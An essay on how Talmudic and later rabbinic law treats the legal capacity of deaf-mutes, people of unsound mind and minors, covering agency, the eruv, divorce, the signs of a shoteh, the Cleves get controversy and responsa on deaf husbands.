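Under the Mishnah in Hadran's *Eruvin 31*, food sent with a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor is not an eruv unless the sender has told another person to receive it from them and set it down. The same rule applies to a carrier who does not accept the law of eruv, whom Rav Hisda identified as a Samaritan. Such a person may be perfectly intelligent, so a lack of da'at is not the only thing that disqualifies a messenger.

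An older teaching in the same discussion applies the rule to animals. If the sender gave the food to an elephant or a monkey and it carried the food to the right place, there is no eruv unless he told someone to receive it from the animal. The rabbis asked how the sender knows that the elephant will arrive. Rav Hisda answered that the sender stands and watches it. They then asked how he knows that the recipient will take the food and set it down, which he cannot see clearly from a distance. Rav Yehiel answered that an agent is presumed to carry out his mission, though Rav Nahman would not rely on this presumption in biblical matters.

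The elephant and the minor are instruments here. They move the food, and the sender may rely on them only while he can see them. The recipient is an agent, so the sender may rely on him even when he is out of sight. People want to rely on software agents in the same way. The comparison with animals is demeaning. Unlike in the case of the traveller's purse, it makes no difference here that the deaf-mute, the minor and the mentally incapacitated person are human, because all that matters about the carrier is whether the food arrives.

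Rav Huna did let a minor collect the food for another kind of eruv, to which neighbours who share a courtyard contribute. Hadran's translation explains that this eruv only joins existing homes, whereas the boundary eruv creates a new residence.

### Why none of them can be an agent

"A person's agent is like himself" is the basic rule of agency. Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korha derived it from the Passover offering, in a passage that Sefaria's *The Algorithm Ate My Homework* reproduces. Exodus has the whole assembly of Israel slaughter the offering, although only one member of each group actually does it. Under this rule, a husband can end his marriage through an agent who hands his wife the get (bill of divorce).

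The Mishnah that allows a deaf-mute (cheresh), a minor and a mentally incapacitated person to write a get (bill of divorce) also bars them from delivering it. The rabbis explained that they lack da'at (legal understanding). An agent needs da'at when he accepts the get and when he delivers it, but losing it in between does not disqualify him. A minor who receives the get from the husband and comes of age on the way therefore may not deliver it, while a hearing man who becomes a cheresh on the way and recovers before he arrives may.

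The Mishnah also bars a blind man from delivering a get, and two blind rabbis disagreed about why. Rav Sheshet thought the reason was that he does not know who gives him the get or whom he gives it to. Rav Yosef replied that a blind man recognises people by their voices, as everyone does at night. He held that the rule concerns a get from abroad, because its bearer must declare that he saw others write and sign it, so a man who saw this and then went blind can still deliver it. Rav Ashi found support for this reading in the Mishnah's wording, which requires "da'at" at the beginning and the end rather than fitness in general.

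Da'at is necessary but not sufficient for agency. A non-Jew cannot deliver a get because the Jewish law of divorce does not apply to him. He can give terumah from his own produce, but not from a Jew's, even with the owner's permission. The school of Rabbi Yannai explained that an agent, like the person who sends him, must be a member of the covenant.

People who cannot act as agents cannot appoint them either. If a minor girl asks someone to receive her get for her, she is not divorced until it reaches her hands, according to a Mishnah quoted on Sefaria. Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli religious academy, explains that many medieval scholars extended this rule to benefits that one person acquires for another. They held that the law presumes agency in such cases because the beneficiary would have agreed, so the acquisition does not work for minors. On that view, the rule that a minor may keep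 land he has bought needs some other basis, perhaps a rabbinic enactment.

The lack of agency also determines who bears a loss. Maimonides discussed a case in which a father sends his small son to a shop, the shopkeeper gives the boy oil and a coin, and the boy loses both. The shopkeeper must pay, because the father sent the boy only to say what was wanted, and the shopkeeper should have sent the oil and coin back with someone who has da'at. If the father had asked the shopkeeper to send them with the boy, the shopkeeper would owe nothing.

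Similarly, in the Mishnah on Sefaria, an owner who leaves his animal with a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor must pay if it gets out and does damage, whereas a shepherd who takes charge of the animal takes over the owner's liability. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Deaf, the Mentally Impaired and the Minor* cites a teaching that an owner who leaves an ox or a pit in the care of a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor is liable for it, even if he had tied up the ox or covered the pit, but that he is not liable for a fire left with them.

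### The courtyard that acquires for its owner

A person can acquire an ownerless object without touching it if it lies in his courtyard. According to Hadran's *Bava Metzia 10*, the rabbis disagreed about whether this works for a minor girl and traced the dispute to two theories. One treats the courtyard as an extension of its owner's hand, so hers would work because a minor can acquire things by hand. The other treats it as the owner's agent, so hers would not work because a minor cannot have an agent. Everyone accepted the first theory for a get, so a girl who cannot appoint a person to receive her get can still receive it through her courtyard.

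A competent person can also count as someone else's hand. Rav Nahman held that one person cannot acquire a lost object for another by picking it up. But if an employer hires a labourer for the day without naming a task, whatever the labourer finds belongs to the employer, because, Rav Nahman explained, the labourer's hand is like the employer's. This applies even though the labourer may quit at midday.

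The law of theft posed a problem for the theory that a courtyard is an agent. A thief pays double if the stolen animal is in his courtyard, just as if it were in his hand. If the courtyard is his agent, he has committed a wrong through an agent, but the law does not recognise agents for wrongdoing. A messenger whose instructions conflict with God's should obey God, so he is responsible if he commits the wrong. Steinsaltz Center's *Me’ila 21a-b* (2019) notes an exception for the misuse of Temple property, where the sender can be liable.

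Ravina answered that the rule protects the sender only when the messenger is himself subject to liability. A courtyard is not, so its owner is liable. Someone asked whether a man who sends a married woman or a slave to steal would then be liable too. The rabbis replied that these messengers do owe the money but cannot pay it yet. Rav Samma said instead that the rule protects the sender when the messenger could have refused, and a courtyard cannot refuse what someone puts in it.

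The two answers give different results when a priest, whom the Torah forbids to marry a divorced woman, sends an ordinary Israelite to betroth one for him. The prohibition doesn't apply to the Israelite, so on Ravina's view the priest is liable. But the Israelite could have refused, so on Rav Samma's view the priest is not liable.

Neither rabbi applied his test to a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor. All three are exempt from every commandment, so Ravina's reasoning would seem to make the sender liable for what they do, even though they cannot be agents in the ordinary sense. Under Rav Samma's reasoning, the sender's liability would depend on whether the messenger could refuse. A ten-year-old whose father tells him to steal can refuse, at least in principle, but some people of unsound mind cannot.

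## When a person counts as of unsound mind

A shoteh cannot marry, deliver a get or sell a loaf of bread, so a court's decision that someone is a shoteh has serious consequences. A court can usually recognise a minor by age and a cheresh by his inability to hear or speak. Unsoundness of mind has no such outward mark, so the Sages described how a shoteh behaves. The Tosefta, as quoted in The Talmud Blog (2013), lists four signs: he goes out alone at night, sleeps in a graveyard, tears his clothes and loses what people give him.

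### One sign or all of them

The version that the Babylonian rabbis first discussed in Hagigah lists only three signs and omits the loss of gifts. Rav Huna held that a person is a shoteh only if he shows all three together, while Rabbi Yohanan thought one was enough. An objector asked why the number should matter, since even one of these acts is proof if the person does it in a deranged way, and all three together are not if he does them in a sensible way.

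The rabbis replied that Rav Huna meant a man who does seem deranged, but whose acts could each have another cause. In Posen Library's translation, the man in the graveyard may want a demon of impurity to rest on him, and the man who tears his clothes may be lost in thought. The man out at night may have had *gandrifas*, which Rashi explained as either an illness caused by worry or a fever that drives a person outside to cool off. When one man does all three things, these excuses are hard to believe. The rabbis compared him to an ox that has gored an ox, a donkey and a camel, after which the law treats it as a danger to every animal.

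Rav Papa thought that Rav Huna would have backed down if he had heard about the fourth sign. The Hebrew text on Sefaria does not settle how far he would have gone. He might have conceded only that tearing one's clothes was enough by itself, since this, like the fourth sign, destroys one's own property, or he might have given up his whole position.

The rabbis of the Jerusalem Talmud gave less weight to the fourth sign. In Posen Library's *The Palestinian Talmud on Mental Impairment*, Rav Huna also offers an alternative diagnosis for this sign, a disorder called *qordiaqos*. Rabbi Avin accepts any single sign as proof except the fourth.

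Most later authorities followed Rabbi Yohanan. *Who Is a Shoteh*, on dafyomi.co.il, translates Karo's ruling, which lists all four signs and treats one as sufficient if the person does it "like a lunatic". According to Fried, the Tosafot (medieval glosses on the Talmud) also require that the person do it regularly and for no apparent reason. A judge who sees one of the signs therefore still has to decide whether it shows an unsound mind.

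*Nafshi BiShe'elati*, a handbook by a rabbi and a doctor (Rosensweig and Harris, 2025), explains that an innocent explanation for odd behavior counts if it fits the person's known habits, but not if somebody invents it to excuse a single act. The person's reason for acting need not be a good one. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder knows that repeating an action is pointless but does it to reduce his anxiety, so he is not a shoteh.

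A delusion is harder to classify, because someone who acts on it may be reasoning well from a false belief. Rosensweig and Harris count a psychotic person as a shoteh because his picture of the world is wrong, so his acts have no real reason behind them. But they also cite Moshe Feinstein, the leading American Orthodox authority of the twentieth century, who argued that no belief, however foolish, makes a person a shoteh. He pointed out that people who worship wood and stone believe something absurd, yet the law holds them responsible. The two positions are hard to reconcile, unless the difference is one of degree and a shoteh is someone who has completely lost touch with his surroundings.

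### Maimonides' test

Some medieval authorities, among them Rabbi Simha of Speyer, took the Talmud's list of signs as complete, so that a person who otherwise behaves normally is a shoteh only if he shows the listed signs. Maimonides used a much broader test in his *Laws of Testimony*. He counted as a shoteh anyone whose mind is regularly confused about a particular matter, even if he "speaks and responds to the point in all other matters", and not just someone who walks about naked, breaks dishes and throws stones (translated in Pollack, Harcsztark and colleagues, 2000, *The Capacity of a Mentally Retarded Person to Consent*).

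Karo, commenting on this passage, took the Talmud's signs as examples, and later rabbis tried to work out what they were examples of. Hayyim Soloveitchik suggested that each represents a broad type of disorder, and Pollack and colleagues describe these types in modern terms as depression and mania. Moshe Natan Kahana-Shapira, whom Rosensweig and Harris quote, thought the signs all show a failure to protect oneself. The person risks his body by going out at night, his soul by going among graves, and his money and dignity by tearing his clothes. On this account, a shoteh has lost his judgement about his own welfare, though he may still be able to argue or do sums.

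A test that covers confusion about a single matter could apply to a great many people, so rabbis who accepted it applied it narrowly, often only to behaviour close to the Talmud's own examples. Asher ben Jehiel considered the case of a woman who wanted a divorce because, she said, her husband's idiocy was growing daily. The other side replied that he merely lacked social graces, and Asher agreed. The *Divrei Chaim*, a later collection of responsa that Fried cites, leaves the dispute between Maimonides and Rabbi Simha unresolved but limits it to people who are irrational in only some respects. Everyone agrees that an obviously insane person is a shoteh, whichever signs he shows.

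Maimonides then added a separate class, the *peti* or simpleton. He wrote that extreme simpletons, who do not notice when two things contradict each other and cannot grasp things as most people do, are "considered to be among the shotim" (translated in the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Status of People with Disabilities in the Jewish Tradition*). He left the decision to the judge because nobody can describe states of mind fully in writing.

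### The divorce at Cleves

On 14 August 1766, Isaac Neiberg of Mannheim married Leah Guenzhausen of Bonn. On the Sabbath after the wedding, he took 94 gold crowns of the dowry and disappeared. Searchers found him two days later in a non-Jew's house in a nearby village and brought him home. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Cleves Get*, he soon told his wife's family that he was in grave danger in Germany and had to emigrate to England. He offered to divorce Leah first so that she would not become an *agunah*, a woman who cannot remarry because she is still married to an absent husband, and the family accepted. Rabbi Israel Lipschuetz supervised the divorce (*get*) at Cleves, near the Dutch border, two weeks after the wedding.

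Isaac's father suspected that Leah's relatives had arranged the whole affair to extract the dowry money. According to Hidabroot's *The Mystifying Disappearance*, he argued that his son had suffered an attack of madness, because Isaac had left town on the Sabbath without telling anyone and had taken money without permission. Rabbi Tevele Hess of Mannheim declared the get invalid and asked other rabbis to confirm his ruling. The Frankfurt court confirmed it and demanded that Lipschuetz himself announce that Leah was still married. The judges took Isaac's talk of danger as a symptom of madness and did not believe he could have recovered in the few days before the divorce.

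The other three rabbis Hess had consulted upheld the get, as did almost every leading scholar of the time, including Ezekiel Landau of Prague and Jacob Emden. The Frankfurt judges publicly burned the responsa of the Polish rabbis who had supported Lipschuetz.

Isaac's conduct hardly matches the Talmud's list, which includes losing what one is given. He took money that he wanted for a journey. To disqualify him, the Frankfurt court needed something like Maimonides' test, under which a man who speaks sensibly can still be a shoteh because of one fixed confusion. It also had to find that this confusion affected his capacity to divorce. Landau and Joseph Steinhardt of Fürth rejected that second finding. According to Pollack and colleagues, both held that Maimonides was defining who may testify and who must keep the commandments, and that a court should examine a man's capacity for other acts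 separately. Landau also thought that Isaac was lucid.

Landau also argued that the get would be valid even if Isaac was a shoteh, because Isaac knew what he was doing. On this view, *da'at* requires a person to understand the act but not its consequences. Pollack and colleagues illustrate the difference with a man who hands a five-dollar bill to every passer-by. He can explain that he gives the money to be friendly, but he does not see that he will soon have none left. For Landau, the gifts would be binding. He relied partly on the Talmud's discussion of a shoteh who writes a get with an adult standing over him. The Tosafot infer from this discussion that a shoteh can perform an act properly if somebody explains it to him.

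Few rabbis accepted this argument, so the wide support for the get does not show that they agreed with Landau's low standard. Most also required a person to understand consequences, a requirement that can protect someone with a mental disability as well as restrict her. Adultery normally ends a marriage, but the *Chochmat Adam*, a later code, lets a married woman with such a disability stay with her husband after she has slept with another man. The code does not count her consent because she did not understand what would follow from the act.

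The Frankfurt position also had a problem with timing. If Isaac had already been of unsound mind at his wedding, he would never have been married and Leah would not have needed a get. The court therefore had to hold that he was sane on the wedding day and insane two weeks later. This is possible, and the flight falls between the two dates, but it leaves a judge very little evidence. The court was cautious partly because a woman who remarries after an invalid get commits adultery. But if the court was right, Leah could not leave the marriage until her husband recovered.

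The couple eventually remarried each other. Out of respect for the Frankfurt rabbi, they left out the wedding blessings, and Isaac told Leah that with this ring she was "still married" to him. Heller, in *Disputatious Divorces*, describes two books of responsa on the case, both in favour of the get. Lipschuetz omitted from his book three responsa that severely criticised Frankfurt.

### Lucid intervals

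A person who is sometimes a shoteh and sometimes lucid has full capacity while lucid. Under Karo's ruling, which *Daf Hashovua Yevamos Daf 31* translates, all his transactions at such times are valid, and he can acquire property for others as well as himself. This gives him a higher status than a minor or a cheresh who trades well, since neither can act for anyone else.

The difficulty is proving his state of mind at the moment of the act. Witnesses must check carefully that the sale did not fall at the beginning or end of an attack. If two witnesses say he was lucid and two say he was not, land stays with the seller, and movable goods stay with whoever has them.

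A shoteh, or person of unsound mind, regains his duties when he regains his capacity. In *Halachic Sensitivity to the Psychotic Individual*, the psychiatrist Strous gives the example of a man who eats the required unleavened bread at Passover while psychotic. If his mind then clears, he must eat it again, because he was exempt the first time. Strous compares this pattern with bipolar disorder. He also notes that the Talmud assumes a shoteh cannot be cured, which treatment has made doubtful.

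A case at Urbino in 1727, which Heller also describes, shows how much can depend on whether a period counts as lucid. Solomon Castello became ill before his wedding to Consolo Moscato and threw himself down a well. He then had periods of sanity, or, as one historian put it, "what was convenient to consider lucidity". Consolo, afraid that the Church would seize her along with him, became engaged to someone else. Castello then recovered and secretly married her. The rabbis decided that both men must divorce her and excommunicated Castello until he agreed. They could demand a divorce from him only because they accepted that he was now of sound mind.

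### A delusion in one area

Feinstein had more success with Landau's argument that a delusion need not affect the rest of a person's capacity. He considered the case of a young man who had spent several years proclaiming that he was the Messiah. The man climbed trees to preach, seized people's belongings and demanded money for their return, and at times walked naked in the street. He stopped, got married, began again soon afterwards and abandoned his wife. Years later Feinstein spoke to him at length about divorcing her. The man answered everything intelligently but still believed he was the Messiah.

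Feinstein allowed the divorce. He started from a comment by the Tosafot that we may assume that someone who behaves like a shoteh in one matter is one in every matter. He reasoned that evidence overrides an assumption, so a man who is clearly lucid about everything else keeps his capacity in those other matters. Fried reports that Feinstein also confined Maimonides' broad test to testimony and the commandments, as Landau had done, so a deluded man who manages his business normally can make valid sales.

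This reading has some support in Maimonides' text, because he put the definition among the laws of testimony and gave exemption from the commandments as the reason a shoteh cannot testify. It also makes practical sense to treat testimony and the commandments differently from a sale. A witness can condemn someone else, and a court cannot easily exempt a man from some commandments and bind him to others according to the subject of his delusion. But Maimonides wrote that such a person is "considered a shoteh", without adding that this applied only in court, and many of his readers took the statement literally.

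Feinstein's other argument did not depend on dividing the mind into areas. He reasoned that the man's intelligence had never really changed, so his marriage was as valid as his divorce. If he was too deranged to divorce, he must also have been too deranged to marry, so his wife would be free either way.

### People who understand little

Someone with an intellectual disability may understand little but do nothing strange. Many rabbis, following Maimonides' remark about simpletons, classed such people with the shoteh. Joshua Falk, who wrote a commentary on Karo's code around 1600, distinguished the two. In his view, a shoteh is wholly confused about something but may understand the rest as well as anyone else, whereas a simpleton understands everything less well than other people but is not wholly confused about anything. Falk concluded that Maimonides barred the simpleton only from testifying.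 The Israel Democracy Institute volume starts from this distinction and argues that confusing the two conditions is unjust to both groups.

Several of the early cases concerned men who had to perform *halitza* so that a brother's widow could remarry. In the fifteenth century, Joseph Colon received a question about a young man whose mind was less clear than other people's. The questioner reported the opposite of each of the Talmud's signs. The young man's clothes were clean, he did not go out alone at night, and he kept his money in a strongbox and remembered that it was there. He had also told his father about some leather they might resell at a profit. Colon replied that minds differ by degrees and that nobody could draw a line among them, so only the signs in Hagigah make a person a shoteh. Anyone else who speaks rationally has full capacity, even if he understands practical matters poorly.

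Colon was using the closed list to include someone among the legally competent. Although the list looks crude as a diagnosis, it protected people with intellectual disabilities, because slowness alone, however severe, did not make a person of unsound mind under it.

About a century and a half later, Joseph di Trani reached a similar result for a man who could not speak but could shop in the market, follow instructions and respond appropriately. Di Trani ruled that the man was competent to carry out a transaction if someone explained it to him and the court saw that he had understood. Both rabbis had a strong reason to be lenient, since a widow's freedom depended on it.

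In the nineteenth century Yom Tov Lipman Heilpern ruled on the case of a man who understood much less. His wife took him to a town where nobody knew him and taught him to answer "yes" when the court asked if he wanted to divorce her. He handed over the get and went home alone, not knowing what had happened. Heilpern ruled that the get was void because the man had no idea what divorce was. The marriage could still be valid, since marrying required him to understand only that money can buy things, as in a shop. *Daf Hashovua* adds that Heilpern said someone should teach the man what divorce is, and that he could then give a valid get if he understood. Under this ruling, a person can have the capacity for one act but not another, and can gain it by being taught.

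Moses Sofer of Hungary (1762–1839), known as the Hatam Sofer, was stricter. He held that people who converse well but cannot follow basic logic lack *da'at*, even if they never do anything insane. He did not consider conversation enough evidence of understanding, because a person can answer appropriately without seeing what follows from what he says. He preferred to keep "shoteh" for people who behave abnormally, and compared those who only lack logic with the cheresh. Like a cheresh, they could make only a rabbinic marriage. Colon would have accepted them as fully competent if they spoke rationally.

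### How far the court judges the individual

In modern practice, the decision is made case by case. Strous stresses that "shoteh" is a legal term, so the court decides who is one, though a psychiatrist may advise the court. Rabbi Farbstein (2020) distinguishes a disorder confined to one matter from partial intellectual disability and from the temporary effects of drink or drugs, and requires the rabbi and the doctor to meet during diagnosis. Fried wants each person with dementia to be assessed separately. He expects halakha to uphold most of their transactions unless they have lost their senses completely. This is a lower standard than that of secular courts, which worry that relatives will pressure people with dementia.

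Older authorities worked in a similar way. Colon warned his correspondent that he had not seen the young man and could not testify about him. When Ephraim Zalman Margulies was asked about a fearful man who avoided people and wanted to divorce, he required a court to examine the man several times on different days. The man's ability to do sums would not settle the matter, since some small children can do them too.

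But this individual judgement mostly concerns whether someone is a shoteh at all. Once a court has decided that he is, the rules for the whole class apply to him, even if he can show that he is skilled at trade. His best hope is to show that he is not a shoteh, or is not one at present.

Some rules also have little to do with the person's own mind. Under biblical law a man could divorce his wife without her consent, even if she was of unsound mind. The Sages forbade divorcing a wife of unsound mind because they feared other men would abuse her. In medieval Germany, a Rabbi Simha asked his colleagues to help a man whose wife had gone mad after losing her child. Simha suggested that the man could divorce her if she knew enough to keep a nut and throw away a pebble. Eliezer ben Joel Halevi refused. He thought she understood less than a child, and he would not weaken the Sages' protection, even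 though her husband would remain childless.

The contrast with deaf people is therefore narrower than it first appears. Rabbis could examine a man of doubtful sanity because they could talk to him, and most of their evidence came from his answers. Di Trani showed that a court could also watch a man shop and follow instructions to judge him if he did not speak, but that man could hear. The Sages used similar evidence when they let a court test a cheresh who wanted to trade. But apart from Rabbi Elazar's suggestion that a deaf person's mind may be clear at times, they did not let such evidence decide whether someone was a cheresh.

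## A deaf husband who can write and a skilled deaf tailor

If a man who neither hears nor speaks writes that he wants to divorce his wife, he gives a court good evidence that he knows what he is doing. The rabbis of the Talmud nevertheless concluded that his writing could not end a marriage he had made while he could still hear. In the seventeenth century Menahem Mendel Krochmal, a rabbi in Moravia, took a similar view of a deaf tailor whose neighbours all knew he was clever.

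### The deaf sons of Yohanan ben Gudgada

The early sages disagreed over whether a cheresh could validly set aside terumah, the priests' share of the produce. According to the Tosefta, Rabbi Yehuda held that he could, citing the sons of Rabbi Yohanan ben Gudgada, who neither heard nor spoke, yet handled all the ritually pure food of Jerusalem. His colleagues replied that a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor may keep food pure because this requires no thought that counts in law, whereas setting aside terumah does.

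The family took purity seriously. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Johanan ben Gudgada*, the father was in charge of closing the Temple gates and ate all his meals at the level of purity required for sacred food.

The colleagues' reply follows the rule that the three have action but not thought. It fairly states what the law of purity demands but describes the sons' minds poorly, because the same rule covers a shoteh, whom nobody would have trusted with a whole city's pure food. It also matters what the sons did. In Yeshivat Chovevei Torah's translation they handled the food, while Rabbi Benjamin Lau (2014), in *Marriage in Sign Language*, says they were responsible for it. If they were in charge, they had to keep track of what had touched what, which is hard to describe as action without thought.

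Rabbi Elazar took a middle position. He held that terumah separated by a cheresh may not go back to ordinary use, because the man might have da'at. In the text Lau translates, the court appoints a trustee who separates the terumah for him. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah notes that his reasoning sounds like a doubt about deaf people in general, but that a sage with that doubt might also have been willing to examine an individual.

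Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel instead narrowed the definition of a cheresh to someone who was deaf from the start. A man who became deaf later may write, and others act on what he has written. Rabban Shimon gave no reason. He may have thought that deafness from birth comes with a mental defect, but Yeshivat Chovevei Torah thinks he more likely had education in mind, since a hearing child picks up what people around him say. It is unclear whether a man who became deaf later must also still be able to speak.

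### Weak but clear, or clear only at times

Rabbi Elazar's doubt persisted in Babylonia. The rabbis in Yevamot had two conflicting reports on whether Shmuel, an early Babylonian authority, required a special offering from a man who slept with the wife of a deaf-mute without knowing she was married. Anyone who may have unknowingly committed a grave sin brings this offering because of the uncertainty.

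In the passage on Sefaria, the rabbis explained both reports by saying that Shmuel shared Rabbi Elazar's doubt about deaf people. They attributed the exemption to a technical rule, under which Shmuel required the offering only when the sinner had two things in front of him, such as two pieces of meat of which one was forbidden, and did not know which he had taken. Here there was only one woman, and the doubt was about the legal status of her marriage.

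Rav Ashi then asked whether Rabbi Elazar thought a deaf person's mind was weak but possibly clear, or clouded with lucid spells. Barmash explains that the answer affects whether the man can divorce. If his mind is always in the same state, his divorce is as valid as his betrothal. If it clears and clouds over, he could marry but not reliably divorce, because he may have betrothed his wife in a clear spell and may be trying to divorce her in a clouded one. The rabbis left the question undecided, and none of them suggested examining the man to find out.

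The same discussion includes a story about Rav Malkiyyu, who found a wife for a deaf-mute living near him and promised her four hundred zuz, a large sum in silver coins, from the man's own property. A deaf-mute husband was not obliged to give his wife a marriage contract, but Rava praised the arrangement as wise. If the man had wanted a maidservant, he said, the community would have bought him one, and a wife would look after him as both wife and servant. Rav Malkiyyu meant well, but we don't learn what the deaf man wanted, and the woman appears only as a useful purchase.

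Lau places Rabbi Elazar's cheresh between "rational" and "not rational" because the cheresh cannot take on responsibility, but others can include him in their common life. Lau also reports that the Tosafot took the law to follow Rabbi Elazar. Karo's ruling that a traveller may give his purse to either a cheresh or a minor fits the majority's view better. The dispute therefore stayed open longer than the later codes suggest.

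### The argument over the written divorce

Under the Mishnah in Yevamot, a deaf-mute who married by gesture may divorce by gesture, but a man who married while he could hear and later became a deaf-mute can never divorce his wife. Rabbi Yohanan ben Nuri asked why a husband who becomes deaf may not give a divorce, when a husband may divorce a wife who becomes deaf. The other Sages answered that a woman can receive a divorce whether she wants it or not, but a man gives one only of his own will.

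A note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Yevamot 14:1* explains why a husband who lost his hearing after marrying differs from one who married by gesture. The first husband's marriage is biblical, and a deaf-mute cannot perform an act of biblical force, even if he can communicate in sign language.

Rav Kahana, citing his teacher Rav, said that if a cheresh can communicate in writing, a court may still write a get for his wife and deliver it. Hadran's *Gittin 71* gives the whole discussion that followed.

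Rav Yosef objected that Rav Kahana had said nothing new, because the Mishnah already covers a husband who has been struck mute. People ask him whether they should write a get, and if he nods, they test him three times to see whether he answers yes and no correctly. In winter, according to Sefaria's *Shulchan Arukh, Even HaEzer 121*, the court might ask whether it should pick summer fruit for him from the tree. Rabbi Zeira replied that Rav Yosef had confused two conditions. A mute man who hears is a pikeach, and Rav Kahana's statement was new because it concerned a man who neither hears nor speaks.

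Leviticus requires an offering from a witness who withholds testimony, but the Sages exempted a mute man because he cannot speak. Rabbi Zeira objected that if writing can replace speech, the man could have written his testimony. Abaye answered that testimony is a special case because Deuteronomy requires it to come from the witnesses' mouths. This supported Rav Kahana, since it implied that writing might be enough where no verse requires speech.

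Someone then quoted an early teaching that a court tests a mute man for testimony, business and inheritance just as it does for divorce. The rabbis read each item narrowly. They took testimony to mean testimony that a woman's husband had died, where the Sages relaxed the usual rules so that she could remarry. They took inheritance to mean which of the man's own sons was the firstborn, and business to mean his own business.

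The next objection came from another early teaching, under which courts act on a deaf-mute's gestures, lip movements and handwriting in dealings over movable goods, but not in divorce. Rav Kahana's defenders could not reconcile this with his ruling, so they argued that the early sages had disagreed. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel applied the teaching only to men deaf from the start, and held that a man who became deaf later may write, while witnesses sign. This preserved Rav Kahana's ruling, but only for men who had once been able to hear.

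The rabbis still had to explain which divorce a man deaf from the start could not give, since he could end his own marriage by gesture. They answered that the teaching referred to divorcing the widow of his hearing brother, whose marriage to him has biblical force. They also considered whether the Sages had extended the ban to a deaf brother's widow, in case people confused the two women, but rejected this because a Mishnah lets him divorce the deaf brother's widow.

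So a deaf man can end a marriage of rabbinic rank with a gesture, but not one of higher rank. A deaf-mute's act never has more than rabbinic rank, however clearly he expresses his wish.

Rabbi Yohanan then reported that Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel's colleagues had disagreed with him. Abaye found support for them in the Mishnah on the husband who becomes deaf. He argued that the word "never" in that Mishnah was surely there to rule out a divorce even if the man can communicate in writing.

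The last step of the argument is hypothetical, though readers often take it as the Talmud's verdict on intelligent deaf people. Rav Pappa said that without Rabbi Yohanan's report he would have thought that nobody disagreed with Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel. He would then have explained "never" as "even though I see that he is sharp", meaning that a court could not act on its impression that the man was clever but could act on his written instructions. Or he might have read the word as only marking a contrast with a wife who goes mad, whom biblical law allows her husband to divorce.

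The phrase about sharpness therefore belongs to an explanation that Rav Pappa would have given if the facts had been different. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah still concludes from the passage that a deaf man keeps his status even if he is clearly intelligent. This is reasonable, because if a man cannot release his wife in writing, a judge's impression that he is clever is unlikely to release her. But the rabbis reached this result by working out which early sages had disagreed, and nobody in the discussion argues that a man who can write down his wishes does not understand them.

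### What the writing was supposed to prove

Yeshivat Chovevei Torah explains that Rav Kahana could have valued writing as evidence of understanding or as a form of speech. Either reason would remove nearly every deaf adult today from the category of deaf-mute, but his ruling was rejected, which counts against both.

Rashi thought that writing mattered because of the mind behind it. In his comment on Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel, quoted in a source sheet on Sefaria, he wrote that a man deaf from the start has never had a clear mind, so his handwriting is not the writing of someone with da'at. A man who learned to write while he could hear did so with a clear mind, so his writing keeps its value after he goes deaf. This explains Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel's distinction, but it assumes without proof that nobody deaf from birth can write with understanding.

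Solomon Luria, a sixteenth-century Polish authority, interpreted the deaf man in Gittin differently, according to The Jewish Press' *Viewing Competency*. He thought the man had learned to write as a child and lost his hearing before he grew up, so his mind never matured. The article infers that Luria might have recognised a deaf person who learned to write as an adult. But Luria's account is hard to reconcile with the husband in the Mishnah, who was already an adult when he lost his hearing, since he had made a biblical marriage, which a minor cannot do.

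### Maimonides on a clear mind

In his *Laws of Divorce*, Maimonides followed the majority and barred the deafened husband from divorcing by gesture or in writing "until he recovers", even though "his mind is fine and clear". The Hebrew for "his mind" is *da'ato*, a form of da'at. Maimonides therefore accepted that a man can have sound da'at and still be unable to perform an act because he belongs to a group that lacks it.

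The paragraph before it deals with a man who has lost only his speech. According to Dafyomi.co.il's summary, the court acts on his instruction if his mind is sound and he passes the test of three questions, or writes "write and give a get to my wife". Maimonides added that such a man is unlike a cheresh. Two husbands could therefore write the same sentence with equally clear minds, and a court would free only the wife of the one who can hear. No text so far supports the formal reading better.

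Joseph Karo, in his commentary on Maimonides, cites a teaching that the scribe and witnesses must hear the husband's voice, which counts against Rav Kahana's view. But a mute husband cannot speak either, and his written instruction is enough, so a requirement of speech for its own sake cannot explain why the law treats the deaf husband differently.

In his earlier commentary on the Mishnah, however, Maimonides wrote that a person who becomes deaf after being able to hear should not separate terumah, which suggests that the separation is valid if he does. Rabbi Michael Abraham, in *A Deaf Person Nowadays*, sees an apparent contradiction between the commentary and Maimonides' code. He suggests that the code may mean only that the man should not divorce, and that a get he has already given would be valid. A questioner objected that "may never divorce" hardly reads like advice, and the objection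 seems right.

Abraham also proposes that Maimonides tied the category to being cut off from other people. But he acknowledges that a man who grew up hearing has already learned from others, and that it is not obvious why deafness in middle age should undo that.

The words "until he recovers" show that the status need not be permanent. The rabbis in Yevamot likewise discussed a deaf-mute who recovers and wishes to keep his wife, and from then on she has a marriage contract. They accepted that a cure ended the status, but they did not count learning to write as a cure.

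Oddly, the code in Sefaria's translation lets a man who was deaf and mute at his wedding divorce by gesture, even if his wife can hear, but a man who married with full capacity and later became deaf cannot divorce. The second man's wife is even worse off, because she remains bound to him for as long as he lives and stays deaf, even if they both want the marriage to end and he can say so in writing.

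### The tailor and the written betrothal

The man who wrote to Krochmal about the tailor was the brother of the tailor's fiancée. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah's *Halakhic Status of a Deaf Person Who Cannot Speak Intelligibly* translates the responsum. The correspondent reported that the tailor could point out in the prayer book the prayers for weekdays, the Sabbath and festivals, and what people added on each holiday. He also reported that the tailor did business with everyone and could sign his name. He concluded that such a man was a mute but not a cheresh.

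He also had a plan for the wedding. Someone would write the betrothal formula, "Behold, you are betrothed to me", on a sheet of paper. The rabbi would show the tailor the words and indicate their meaning with gestures, and the tailor would nod. The townspeople said the tailor could read and would understand the formula.

Krochmal answered that he knew this tailor. The man neither heard nor spoke, so he was a cheresh and not a mute. He was very clever, but that made no difference, since "we do not differentiate between the chereshim". Krochmal didn't ask whether the tailor had been deaf from birth, and under the majority's view in Gittin he didn't need to.

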